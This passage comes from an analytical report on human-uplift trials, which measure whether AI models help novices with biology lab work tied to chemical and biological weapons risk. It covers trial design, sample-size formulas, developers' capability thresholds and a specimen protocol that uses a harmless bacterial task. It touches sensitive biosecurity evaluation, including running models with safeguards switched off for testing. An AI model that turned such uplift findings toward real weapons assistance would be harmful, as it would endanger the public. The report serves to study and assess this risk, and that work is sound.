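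Special access matters more for weapons planning, where the RAND and OpenAI trials ran into refusals, than for tasks that look like ordinary science. Zhang and colleagues found large gains on biology questions despite existing safeguards.

Even researchers who only need a public model can lose access to the version they planned to test. A researcher working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If this happens during a trial, early and late participants have effectively used different models.

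### Whether talent is the main barrier

Righetti concludes that the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially those who are very good at operations, the daily work of running a trial. Paying 153 participants is easy compared with making sure that they all have working equipment and follow the rules, and that their samples reach the right people without revealing who had access to a chatbot. The interviews partly support his conclusion, since few people in the field have run more than one trial.

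But his evidence comes mainly from one trial that did get funding, and his post also advertises jobs at Active Site. Teams that couldn't raise the money would probably give a different answer. Active Site itself writes that repeating large trials will take "sustained commitment and resources", and invites funders to get in touch.

Talent and cost are also hard to separate, because steady funding lets an organisation keep its staff between trials. If a team breaks up after each grant, the organisation has to train new people for the next trial.

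Righetti's claim seems right for another trial with novices of about the same size. Active Site has already worked out the tasks and procedures, several funders could afford $1.9 million, and an experienced team could do the work faster. For a much larger trial, or a long one with experts, cost looks at least as important. Neither explanation fits the big AI developers well, because they have money, scientists and full access to their own models. Yet the Future of Life Institute credited only one of seven with an uplift trial in July 2025. The small number of trials they run probably has more to do with release schedules, secrecy and the lack of a strong incentive to run a trial whose result could delay a product.

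### A trial every six months

Righetti accepts that running a trial for every new model isn't feasible. He proposes a separate series of in-depth trials, perhaps two a year at first and more later, each testing several models. Developers would keep running benchmarks on each new model, and the trials would show how far those benchmarks could be trusted. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government AI safety institutes could run them.

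Trials as small as Active Site's couldn't support a precise forecast of a new model's uplift from its benchmark score. Suppose one trial found that models scoring 50% on a benchmark raised novices' success rate by 5 percentage points, and the next found that models scoring 60% raised it by 10. A developer might then expect a new model that scored 65% to raise it by 12 or 13 points. But Active Site's 95% interval for the core sequence was almost 17 points wide, so a difference of 5 points between two trials of that size could easily be due to chance. Two trials could still reveal a large jump in uplift, or show that benchmark scores had risen a lot while uplift had barely changed.

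This proposal is in some tension with Righetti's argument about costs. If models beat most benchmarks within months, a benchmark may stop being informative before the next trial. Someone would have to keep writing harder benchmarks and comparing each new one with trial results.

Two trials a year would also leave long gaps at the pace of 2025. If a model were released just after one trial closed to new models, its results could take about 14 months to appear, with almost six months until the next trial started, two for the laboratory work and six more for publication. Developers could see the results before publication, and Righetti thinks teams can shorten the process without losing rigour. The Active Site trial ended more than a year ago and no repeat has been published yet, so the field is well behind his schedule.

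Because of these gaps, Righetti limits the proposal to release decisions that are reversible "at least to a meaningful degree". A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards for everyone if a later trial shows that the model is more dangerous than expected. He considers a few months of higher risk tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He writes that the proposal also fails if the possible harm between trials is too great or the next trial is too far away.

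Even when a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can only partly undo its release. It can block future requests, but it can't take back a protocol that someone has already saved.

Openly released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, don't meet the condition. Anyone can download them, keep a copy and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall or update those copies. Evidence from a trial would therefore have to come before the release, so the time a trial takes is again a problem. The developer could delay the release until a trial was finished. It could also rely on an earlier trial of closed models, provided they had run without safeguards and were at least as capable as the open model, including in biology. Relying on an earlier trial would work only while open models lagged behind closed ones by longer than a trial takes.

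## Design choices and what each one costs

A laboratory trial can cost nearly $2 million, so researchers have to decide early which question they most want to answer. Most later design choices depend on that decision. A more realistic trial is often harder to interpret, and making its results clearer usually requires more participants.

### The question and the comparison

Some researchers want to know how much a model helps people today, and others how much it would help once people had learned to use it better. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the 16 interviews, quotes a researcher who says people often confuse the two questions. Another interviewee expected someone who had never used generative AI to show little uplift at first, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it.

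Researchers can measure how much a model helps people today by recruiting participants with ordinary AI skills and giving them an ordinary chatbot. Training participants intensively and giving them the best tools available lets researchers estimate how much the model could help people later. Later help matters more when a developer can't withdraw a model after release, but estimating it requires guessing how skilled future users will be. A trial can address both questions by giving extra training to a randomly chosen half of the participants who use the model, though this leaves fewer people in each group.

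The next choice is what the comparison group can use. Suppose 10% of people succeed with only the internet, 20% with last year's models and 25% with a new model. A trial comparing the new model with the internet needs about 97 people per arm, by the sample-size formula below. Comparing it with last year's models takes about 1,090 per arm, because the gap is only 5 points instead of 15.

Researchers could also let the comparison group use whatever tools people normally use, including AI. The trial then measures what a new release adds to existing tools, but those tools improve every year. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. If five releases each add 5 points to the one before, no single trial looks alarming, even though the total rise is 25 points.

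For dangerous capabilities, the internet without AI seems the best main comparison because it changes least. It still changes, since a firewall can block chatbots but can't remove articles written with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions an attempt by Anthropic to avoid this by allowing only "2023 level online resources". If money allows, a second comparison group with older models would show how much of the uplift is new.

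### What people in the model arm use

A chatbot in a browser is the simplest treatment and the closest to what most people have. More elaborate tools don't always help. Romero-Severson and colleagues first tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech, expecting beginners to prefer it to text. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to reading instructions. Its guidance also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The team switched to a text-only reasoning model, which seemed to solve the problem, though users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

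*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues in May 2026, has 33 guidelines, which include giving both arms the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the comparison group. Otherwise, a better-organised screen could account for part of the apparent effect of AI. Matching the interfaces is easy for a chat window beside a search engine but harder for an agent that runs software by itself, because little interface is left without the AI. An agent may also do so much of the work that participants hardly affect the result, so a trial with agents should include some runs without people.

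Letting only the model arm send experiments to an automated laboratory creates a bigger problem of the same kind, because the trial then measures the combined effect of the model and the laboratory. The hypothetical success rates below show how misleading the result could be.

| | Internet only | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants do the bench work | 5% | 10% |
| An automated laboratory does it | 25% | 50% |

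A trial with only the top-left and bottom-right groups would find a gain of 45 points. Access to the laboratory alone adds 20 of those points, and the model adds the other 25 when the laboratory does the work. When people work by hand, the model adds only 5. The full four-group design costs more, but it is the only one of these designs that shows whether automation makes a model more useful to a novice.

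An outside team needs the developer's cooperation to turn off the model's safeguards and test the underlying model. This gives the developer some influence over the team's trial.

Giving participants several models lets them check one model's answer against another's. This design suits a government that wants to know what frontier AI makes possible, but a developer can't use the result to judge its own model.

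The last choice about the treatment is whether to fix the model's version. A fixed version makes the result easy to describe, but it may be out of date by the end of a long trial, and the developer must promise to keep it available. If researchers add new models as they come out, as Active Site did, the comparison between the arms stays fair as long as everyone in the model arm gets them at the same time. But the result describes a changing set of models, and researchers can't tell how much each one contributed. Paskov and colleagues warn that an unannounced update is worse, because researchers may not know that the treatment has changed.

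### Training, teams and assignment

Most of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants in a test of maximum capability should be trained in AI use or already familiar with it. If only the model arm gets the training, biology examples could teach that group something about the task. Hong and colleagues therefore gave all participants the same four-hour course before assigning them to arms, and used general examples unrelated to the study tasks. This meant about 300 hours of training for people who would not use a chatbot in the trial.

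Four hours of training may be too little for a trial about later help. Hong and colleagues suggest stronger and more frequent training. But more training makes participants less like ordinary novices, so researchers should measure their AI skill before the trial and again at the end.

Participants can work alone or in teams. Working alone matches the threat from one isolated person and gives one result per participant. Teams give only one result each but should succeed more often. Suppose each person has a 6.6% chance of success without a model and 13.2% with one, members' chances are independent, and a team of three succeeds whenever at least one member would have. Teams then succeed 18.5% of the time without a model and 34.6% with one. By the formula below, each arm needs about 115 teams (345 people), compared with 318 people working alone. Teams therefore need slightly more participants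 under these assumptions, but many more if members mostly make the same mistakes.

Shared equipment can link people's results even when they work alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a participant who contaminates a laboratory hood and ruins the samples of whoever uses it next. Active Site kept its two arms in separate spaces, which helps stop people sharing a chatbot's advice. But if each space has its own equipment, a contaminated hood will harm only one arm's results, and the difference will look like an effect of AI. Swapping the arms' rooms halfway through would reduce this risk.

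With a few hundred participants, chance can also put more of the able people in one arm. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend measuring AI skill and subject knowledge first, grouping people by the results, and then randomising within each group in small batches. In a batch of four, for example, two people go to each arm. Active Site grouped people only by whether they preferred morning or afternoon sessions, to ensure there was enough laboratory space. A repeat of the trial could also group them by score on the nonverbal reasoning test, which predicted success at cell culture.

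Active Site took unusual care over randomisation. An independent statistician made the draw at a time the team had registered in advance, using numbers from a public source of randomness run by NIST, the American standards agency. This meant nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result.

The simplest design assigns each person to one arm for the whole study. Other designs give more information from the same number of people, or let researchers answer more questions, but they require further assumptions.

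| Design | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Each person in one arm | A simple comparison that works for long tasks | More people |
| Crossover, with each person in both conditions | Fewer people, especially when skill varies widely | Learning carries over between tasks |
| Factorial, which varies two things at once | Estimates for both from the same people | Little power to show how one changes the other's effect |
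| Rolling, with new groups as models come out | Up-to-date results and a permanent team | Continuous funding and a constant need for new internet-only participants |

A study can also use different designs for different tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did for short questions and long coding tasks.

The main difficulty in a factorial trial is measuring the interaction, or how much one factor changes the effect of the other. Gipiškis and colleagues estimate that this takes about four times as many people as measuring a main effect of the same size. If 636 people are enough to measure the effect of a model, it would take about 2,500 to measure an equally large difference between the model's effects with and without an automated laboratory.

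A rolling trial can use fewer participants by comparing several models with the same group. Comparing three models with one internet-only group takes four groups, while three separate trials would take six. But if the shared group happens to do badly, all three models will look better than they are. Each model also has to be compared with internet-only participants from the same months, since the web and people's familiarity with AI keep changing.

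Companies often release products in stages, and one interviewee suggested that researchers could run studies more cheaply by comparing people who get a model early with similar people who get it later. This works for office tasks that companies already measure, but it would work poorly for biology, where researchers would still have to provide the laboratory.

### What to measure

Romero-Severson and colleagues propose that a laboratory task should be, in order of importance, safe, hard to do without AI, representative of a stated threat, divided into segments, and scored with little need for judgment. The task has to stay safe even when people make mistakes, which rules out materials that are harmless on their own but that a beginner could mix into something hazardous.

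These requirements can conflict because the most representative tasks are often the least safe, and one harmless task can represent only part of a real project. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule it out on others. The interviewee also recommended asking experts before the trial how well the task represents the danger, so that nobody can wait for an unwelcome result before calling it a poor test.

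Completing the whole task is the outcome closest to what people worry about. But this measure doesn't distinguish someone who fails at the last step from someone who never starts, so a trial with few successes provides little information. Counting the steps people reach uses more of the data, but each step has to take some skill, and some steps in the Active Site trial did not.

In a segmented trial, people who fail one stage get a working sample for the next, so everyone attempts every stage. Like the staged chemistry trial described earlier, this design shows which stages the model helps with, but not how often one person would complete them all without the supplied samples.

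Time to completion is a useful measure when most people finish. Comparing only those who finish is misleading, because a model that helps slower people succeed will raise the average time among finishers. Hong and colleagues avoided this by using restricted mean time, which counts anyone who hasn't succeeded by the end as having taken the whole trial. If one person in a 56-day trial takes 20 days, another takes 40 and a third never succeeds, their restricted mean is (20 + 40 + 56)/3, or about 39 days. This method produced the estimate that participants with models succeeded at cell culture six days sooner. A difference in restricted mean time could reflect faster work, more successes or both.

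Quality scores can show small improvements, but they depend on the graders when no instrument can measure the work. Gipiškis and colleagues suggest a minimum reliability of about 0.7, where reliability is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in the work. At 0.7, a trial needs about 43% more participants than it would with perfect grading (1/0.7 = 1.43). If a second grader scores everything and researchers average the two scores, reliability rises to about 0.82 and the trial needs only 21% more participants than with perfect grading. Paying another grader will often cost less than recruiting more participants.

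Gipiškis and colleagues want researchers to name one main outcome, and the smallest effect that would matter in practice, before a trial starts.

### Keeping the arms apart and the assessors blind

The measured effect shrinks if some people in the internet-only arm secretly use AI. For example, if a model raises the success rate from 6.6% to 21.6%, but one in ten people in the internet-only arm use it too, that arm's success rate rises to 8.1% and the gap falls from 15 points to 13.5. The trial then needs about 105 people per arm, instead of 81, to detect the gap.

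Active Site banned study at home and lent participants laptops and phones with AI blocked. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about other precautions, such as scheduling the arms at different times, recruiting people who don't know each other and monitoring the comparison group's use of AI. Some practitioners also let participants admit to cheating after the trial without losing pay.

Each precaution makes the trial less realistic, because a real novice can study at home and ask a friend. A bonus for success may tempt the comparison group to cheat. The bonus still seems worthwhile in a supervised laboratory with controlled devices, but it is riskier in an online trial, where each participant has a phone within reach.

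Removing people who break the rules, as some practitioners recommend, could bias the main result. Those in the comparison group who turn to a chatbot may be the ones who were struggling, so removing them would leave a stronger group. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend keeping everyone in their assigned arm for the main analysis and estimating the effect of actual use separately. The amnesty is still useful because it gives researchers the numbers for that second estimate.

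Researchers cannot fully hide from participants whether they have a chatbot, so participants' expectations may affect the result. Some practitioners regard this as a bias, while others see it as part of how AI affects people in real life. Both views are reasonable, depending on the purpose of the trial. Researchers who want to know what a model can teach should try to remove the effect of confidence, but they should leave it in if they want to predict what people will attempt. At a minimum, they can ask participants beforehand how they expect to do and log how long they work.

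Hiding which arm each result came from is relatively easy when the aim is to blind the people judging the results. Active Site did it with two couriers and a system of code names. Written work needs more care, because a grader may recognise a chatbot's style. Researchers can remove formatting and ask graders to guess which arm each document came from. If the graders are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

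### How many people to recruit

For an outcome that people either achieve or don't, the number needed in each arm is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, z₁ depends on the significance level (1.96 for a two-sided 5% test), and z₂ depends on the power (0.84 for 80% power).

In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the internet-only arm completed the core sequence. Detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about 318 people per arm. In the formula, the first part is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, the part in square brackets is 0.0616 + 0.1146 = 0.1762, and the squared difference is 0.066² = 0.00436. The earlier figure of 440 for the same sequence is higher because it was calculated for 90% power and a slightly smaller effect.

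| People needed per arm | 5% level, 80% power | 0.5% level, 80% power | 0.5% level, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2% | 318 | 539 | 802 |
| Rise of 15 points, from 6.6% to 21.6% | 81 | 137 | 204 |

The formula is an approximation that works poorly when successes are rare. Exact tests, such as the one Hong and colleagues used, need more people. With a standard correction, the figures in the first column rise to about 350 and 94.

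A developer who wants to show that a model adds little has to calculate the sample size needed to rule out a given rise in the success rate. If the model makes no difference and the success rate is 6.6% in both arms, ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points or more takes about 305 people per arm, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test.

Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. This works well if the model makes the task achievable, because detecting a rise from 0% to 15% takes only about 45 people per arm, while detecting a rise from 50% to 65% takes about 167. It works badly if the task stays nearly impossible even with the model, as the core sequence did in the Active Site trial.

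A task that a quarter to a half of the comparison group can complete is a safer choice when nobody knows how much the model helps. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making an easy task harder by limiting time, leaving out materials or mislabelling samples. A time limit is easy to adjust during a pilot. Mislabelled samples test whether people can find a fault rather than follow a procedure, so they are suitable only for trials meant to measure that skill.

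Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots because their own gave such a poor forecast. If nine of 30 people succeed in a pilot without AI, the true rate could be from about 17% to 48%. Over that range, the number of participants needed per arm to detect a 15-point rise varies only from 125 to 168, but the number needed to detect a doubling changes several-fold. Specifying the rise in percentage points is therefore much less risky when the pilot may be inaccurate.

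### The dispute over standards

Gipiškis and colleagues defend their 0.5% significance level for new claims by arguing that false positives are a serious danger, because early studies set precedents for the field and researchers can analyse the same data in many ways. They would allow a less strict level for direct repeats of earlier trials and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They also prefer words such as "suggestive" or "strong" to simply calling a result significant or not.

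When no better estimate is available, Gipiškis and colleagues advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size at the 0.5% significance level with 80% power takes about 170 to 300 people per arm, and few existing trials were that large. A trial of 110 people in total, the median size in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, could detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

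Romero-Severson and colleagues argue against formal tests on the grounds that people differ too much in talent, temperament and motivation, that success is too hard to measure, and that regulators don't yet need a single yes-or-no answer. They would instead record the number and type of mistakes at each stage and watch closely how people use the model. Their discovery of the red-button problem shows the value of this approach, since they would have missed it if they had measured only the success rate.

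The argument about variation between people is weaker than it looks. Random assignment spreads talented and motivated people across both arms, and the sample-size formula for a pass-or-fail outcome already allows for differences between them. Detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 20% takes the same number of people whether everyone in an arm has the same chance of success or a few talented people account for all the successes. Variation does limit how far the result applies to other people, but it would also do so in an observational study.

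They suggest instead setting the size of the model arm by dividing 1 by the chance that an attacker would give up using AI after a failed attempt. If that chance is 1%, the arm should have about 100 people. They reason that someone so persistent could benefit from a method that works only once in 100 tries. But if 1% of participants succeed, an arm of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people. Also, 100 people who each try once don't learn from earlier failures, as one person trying 100 times would.

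The stricter 0.5% level makes a trial more likely to miss real effects, which matters more in safety testing than in most research and is the error that Vaccaro and colleagues most want to avoid. A trial could combine the 0.5% level with the 95% power they ask for, but it would then need about 1,600 people to detect a doubling, ten times as many as Active Site recruited. Until someone funds a trial that large, the 0.5% level seems reasonable for announcing that a model helps people, but unreasonable as the standard of evidence required before anyone takes precautions. The confidence interval is more useful for deciding on precautions because it shows how large an effect the trial failed to rule out.

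Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following their guidelines leads to better research. They also discourage teams from following only some of the guidelines, because a weakness in one area can undermine strengths in another. Following all of them would be hard for a four-person team, but any trial can already name its main outcome in advance, keep every participant in the analysis and hide from assessors which arm each participant was in. These steps take few resources compared with recruiting hundreds more people.

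There is more agreement about reporting. The 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* are for benchmarks, but an appendix gives provisional advice for uplift trials. Researchers should report how they chose the task, whether experts in the field advised them, how they defined and recruited novices, and what they did to prevent cheating. They should also report what training participants received, which models they used, whether safeguards were on and what other tools were available. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote the standard, suggest that researchers show an independent body, such as a government AI institute, any details that could help an attacker, and publish that body's statement that it has seen them.

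Practitioners also want shared libraries of tasks, which would make results easier to compare and spread the cost of piloting. But researchers might then all study the same few tasks because they are convenient, and developers might learn to do well on them.

### A specimen protocol

The trial outlined here would use current models and about as many participant-hours as Active Site's trial, but with more participants and a shorter task. It would also test what happens when someone other than the participant does the bench work.

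| Choice | Specimen trial | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much current models help trained users who are new to biology | Says less about untrained users |
| Participants | 350 adults with at most two weeks of laboratory experience, working alone | Says nothing about experts or teams |
| Comparison | Internet with AI blocked | Doesn't show what the newest models add to older ones |
| Model arm | Two or three frontier models, as chatbots and agents, with fixed versions and biology safeguards off | Needs developers' help and can't rank the models |
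| Second factor | Half of each arm do their own bench work, and technicians do it for the other half | Adds staff and halves each group |
| Training | Two days in AI use for everyone, with no biology | Takes time from people who won't use AI |
| Task | Get harmless teaching-laboratory bacteria to make a coloured protein, within 15 four-hour sessions | Leaves out viruses, human cells and buying materials |
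| Main outcome | Whether an instrument detects enough of the protein | Ignores partial progress |
| Other outcomes | Correct choice of materials, stage reached, restricted mean time | Can't replace the main outcome |

The technicians stand in for an automated laboratory. They would follow each participant's written instructions exactly, without knowing which participants had a model, and report what happened so the participant could try again. A safety officer would check every plan first and record any change. Technicians are easier to arrange than robots and can handle badly formatted instructions, but they must not correct participants' mistakes.

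Before recruiting anyone, the team would have AI agents work through the instructions and the inventory on a computer. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommends this as a cheap way to find confusing tasks and loopholes. Agents don't behave like people, so the team would then run a pilot with 30 novices using only the internet. Some would do their own bench work, and the rest would have a technician. If far fewer than a quarter or far more than half of the novices succeeded, the team would change the time limit and run another pilot.

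The team would then register the main outcome, the analysis and the smallest rise that would matter, which is 15 points here. An independent statistician would sort people by reasoning score and AI skill, then randomly assign them to four groups of 87 or 88. Everyone would use borrowed devices in supervised sessions, and the groups would rotate between rooms. Participants would get a small bonus for success and an amnesty at the end.

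The power calculation assumes that 30% of people succeed without a model and 45% with one, averaged over the two ways of doing the bench work. With 175 people per arm, the trial would have about 80% power to detect that difference at the 5% level, even with an exact test. At the 0.5% level, it would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the same 15-point rise, but more than an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point rise. The team would report the estimate and its interval whatever the p-value.

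Comparing the four groups would also help show why models do or don't improve results. If people with models do better only when technicians do the bench work, the advice is probably good and hands-on skill is the obstacle. If models don't help in either case, the advice is probably poor or people aren't using it well, and the chat logs could help separate those two explanations. The trial has less power for this comparison. It could reliably detect a difference between the effects of models with and without technicians only if that difference were at least about 29 points, so a smaller one would be a reason for another trial.

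The trial would take 21,000 participant-hours (350 people attending 15 four-hour sessions), compared with about 22,600 for Active Site. The two days of training would add about 5,600 hours if each day lasted eight hours. Recruiting more than twice as many people and paying technicians would also raise the cost. With room for 80 people in the morning and 80 in the afternoon, the team could run the trial in three rounds of three weeks each, with all four groups in every round. The developers would have to keep the same model versions available for all three rounds.

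## Which findings would change a decision

Developers decide whether to release a new model, which safeguards to switch on or relax, and whether to publish the weights. Governments decide what rules apply to every developer. These decisions need different evidence, partly because some are easier to reverse than others. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company aims to strengthen its filters within days or weeks of learning that someone has found a way round them. A law can take years to change, and nobody can recall published weights.

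A trial's result alone will rarely determine whether a company releases a model, because the company can usually release it with stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Trials matter more for choosing those safeguards and for deciding whether to release a model's weights, where that compromise isn't available.

### What the thresholds ask for

Developers' policies require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability, called capability thresholds. Anthropic describes these requirements as "if-then" commitments. The company has revised its policy many times since 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

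*CB Threat Models*, an online summary, defines the CB-1 threshold as a model's ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic background. A trial can come fairly close to testing this, since most participants in the Active Site trial were undergraduates in those subjects. But participants can only make a harmless stand-in for a weapon, and "significantly" is not quantified. Two people could therefore accept the same trial result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

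There is less evidence on chemical weapons. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes.

Anthropic now treats its best models as past CB-1. *CB Threat Models* reports that Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold, partly because the model's advice saves even experts a lot of time. That reason applies more to experts than to the people CB-1 describes. Anthropic assessed the later Claude Opus 5 by comparison, judging it no riskier than Mythos 5 in this area, and applied the same protections as for Opus 4.8. For a company that already has the safeguards, a new novice trial would mainly show whether it could relax them or how strict they need to be.

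CB-2 is much harder to test. Anthropic changed the threshold's wording in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of the change, says the old wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording is about whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it affects which trial is relevant. If trained biologists worked much faster with a model, that could have counted as crossing the old threshold. Under the new wording it would count for less, unless the model replaced someone the team would otherwise have needed. The difference may be smaller in practice, because MCNAIR describes Anthropic's assessment as also covering whether models meaningfully accelerate experts.

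A trial could measure substitution directly by giving three groups of teams the same new but harmless design problem. One group would include a leading specialist, another would have a model instead, and the rest would have neither. If their average scores are S, M and B, the share of the specialist's contribution that the model replaces is

(M − B) / (S − B)

With scores of 65, 55 and 30, the model replaces (55 − 30)/(65 − 30), or about 71%. The trial would be small because there are few world-leading specialists, and it would cover only the design stage. Expert judgment will probably remain the main evidence on CB-2 for some time.

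OpenAI's concern is closer to CB-1. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) quotes the company's warning that models could help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats. A trial with novices could test this claim just as well as it could test CB-1. The same paper notes that Google DeepMind's safety framework also has formal thresholds with matching safeguards. A trial can show that a model has crossed any developer's threshold only if the threshold specifies who gets the help, what they could do without it and how much improvement counts.

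### The bounds of 2.8 and 5

In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic said that total uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Results in between would need more investigation. Anthropic also gave "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the 5-times threshold.

The numbers come from a threat analysis that Anthropic summarised in one sentence. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic says it studies the bottlenecks in making a weapon and estimates how often people would complete the whole process with and without a model. It says it isn't sure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. Any such bound depends on the starting risk. If the chance of a successful attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, multiplying it by 2.8 adds 1.8 in 10,000. If the chance is 1 in 1,000,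 the same multiple adds ten times as much.

Anthropic applied these bounds to its trial of written plans and called this conservative, presumably because a model should help more with writing a plan than with carrying it out. That seems right for the lower bound, but the trial could not have reached the upper one. If raw uplift means the difference between the two scores, it could not have reached 0.8 either, because the internet-only score was 25% and the difference could therefore be at most 0.75.

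Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, the bound under which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable. Anthropic still decided that the ratio was too close to the bound to rule out danger, and the trial's small size supports that decision. With about nine people per group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.6 if the published "± 13%" is a standard deviation, and from below 1 to above 5 if it is a standard error.

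The trial was also only one of several tests, and they disagreed.

| Test of Claude Opus 4 | Level set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written plans, people with the model | 2.8 times acceptable, 5 times a significant risk | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task, model alone | Below 50% reassuring, above 80% a concern | 83%, best of five attempts |
| Second long virology task, model alone | Same | 72%, within five attempts |
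| Questions on biological weapons, model alone | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.70 in the same trial and scored 55% and about 64% on the virology tasks. Anthropic released it without the stronger protections. The version of Opus 4 used in the trial was an early one, probably less capable than the released model. The trial contributed to different decisions about the two models, but neither decision depended on it alone. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the stronger protections for Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional".

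The Active Site trial later tested models of the same generation, including Opus 4, on laboratory work. The upper end of its 95% interval for the core sequence was a ratio of 2.62, just under the bound Anthropic considered acceptable. By that standard, the laboratory result was more reassuring than the written one. It would still have been a weak reason to remove the protections, because the margin was small and the trial left out much of what an attacker would need to do.

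### From a trial result to an estimate of risk

A weapon takes many steps, and multiplying the uplift on one step may overstate the uplift on all of them. Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task but only 1.32 for the actual sequence. Multiplying 1.42 over three tasks would have given about 2.9, just above Anthropic's lower bound.

Multiplying is correct if each step is measured among people who have completed the ones before it. The trial's results can be split up in this way:

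| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at cell culture | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 | 1.25 |
| Of those, produced the virus | 9 of 42 | 14 of 53 | 1.23 |
| Of those, also succeeded at cloning | 5 of 9 | 4 of 14 | 0.51 |
| All three | 5 of 76 | 4 of 77 | 0.79 |

The three ratios multiply to exactly the ratio for the whole sequence. The low figure for cloning comes from only nine successes, so it is very uncertain. Multiplying the ordinary ratios for the three tasks gives about 1.6 instead, but this counts the gain in cell culture twice, because nobody could attempt virus production without cell culture.

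An invented example can show a more general cause of the gap between 2.9 and 1.32. Suppose one novice in ten is very able and has an 85% chance of success at each of three tasks, while the rest have a 10% chance. If a model doubles everyone's odds of success at each task, those chances rise to 92% and 18%.

| | Without a model | With a model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed at one task | 17.5% | 25.6% | 1.46 |
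| One person succeeds at all three | 6.2% | 8.3% | 1.33 |
| Three people, one task each, all succeed | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.1 |

Most of the extra successes at single tasks are by weaker novices, who then fail at another task. Nearly everyone who completes the whole sequence is one of the few stronger novices, who already had little room to improve. The model therefore improves completion of the sequence by less than it improves success at a single task. The figures in the example happen to be close to the trial's 1.42 and 1.32. The trial's two estimates also cover different tasks, since 1.42 is a prediction for a new task similar to all five in the study, while 1.32 is for three particular tasks, including cloning, where models seemed to help least.

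Cubing is appropriate in the last row of the table, where a group picks a different novice at random for each task. The chances are then independent, and the ratio rises to 3.1. But this group is much less likely to succeed than a single novice, with or without a model, so anyone who looked only at the ratio would worry about the wrong attackers.

What matters for public safety is the number of additional attacks that succeed. If N people try, a model raises their chance of completing the laboratory work from p₀ to p₁, and a fraction q of those who complete it also get through everything else, the model adds

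N × q × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose 100 people try and one in 20 of those who manage the laboratory work gets through the rest.

| Success in the laboratory | Multiple | Additional successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% → 0.5% | 5 | 0.02 |
| 6.6% → 13.2% | 2 | 0.33 |
| 30% → 40% | 1.33 | 0.50 |

Of the three results, the fivefold improvement adds the least risk, so a rule that treats a 5-fold improvement as dangerous and a 1.33-fold improvement as safe would rank them in the wrong order.

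No trial has measured N or q. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the chain that leads to harm. If a model also doubled the chance of completing the steps outside the laboratory, the number of additional attacks in the middle row would rise from 0.33 to 0.99, so a trial of laboratory work alone would miss two-thirds of the added risk.

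The number of people who attempt an attack could also change. If publicity about AI doubled that number, it would add 0.33 attacks even if the models were useless. Anthropic lists the number of potential attackers among the main uncertainties in its threat model, along with how long they would need access to a model and how complex the process is.

### What forecasters made of the Active Site result

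One way to fill in the missing numbers is to ask people who are good at estimating them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the Active Site results came out. Parry and colleagues report the median forecasts for the core sequence:

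| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

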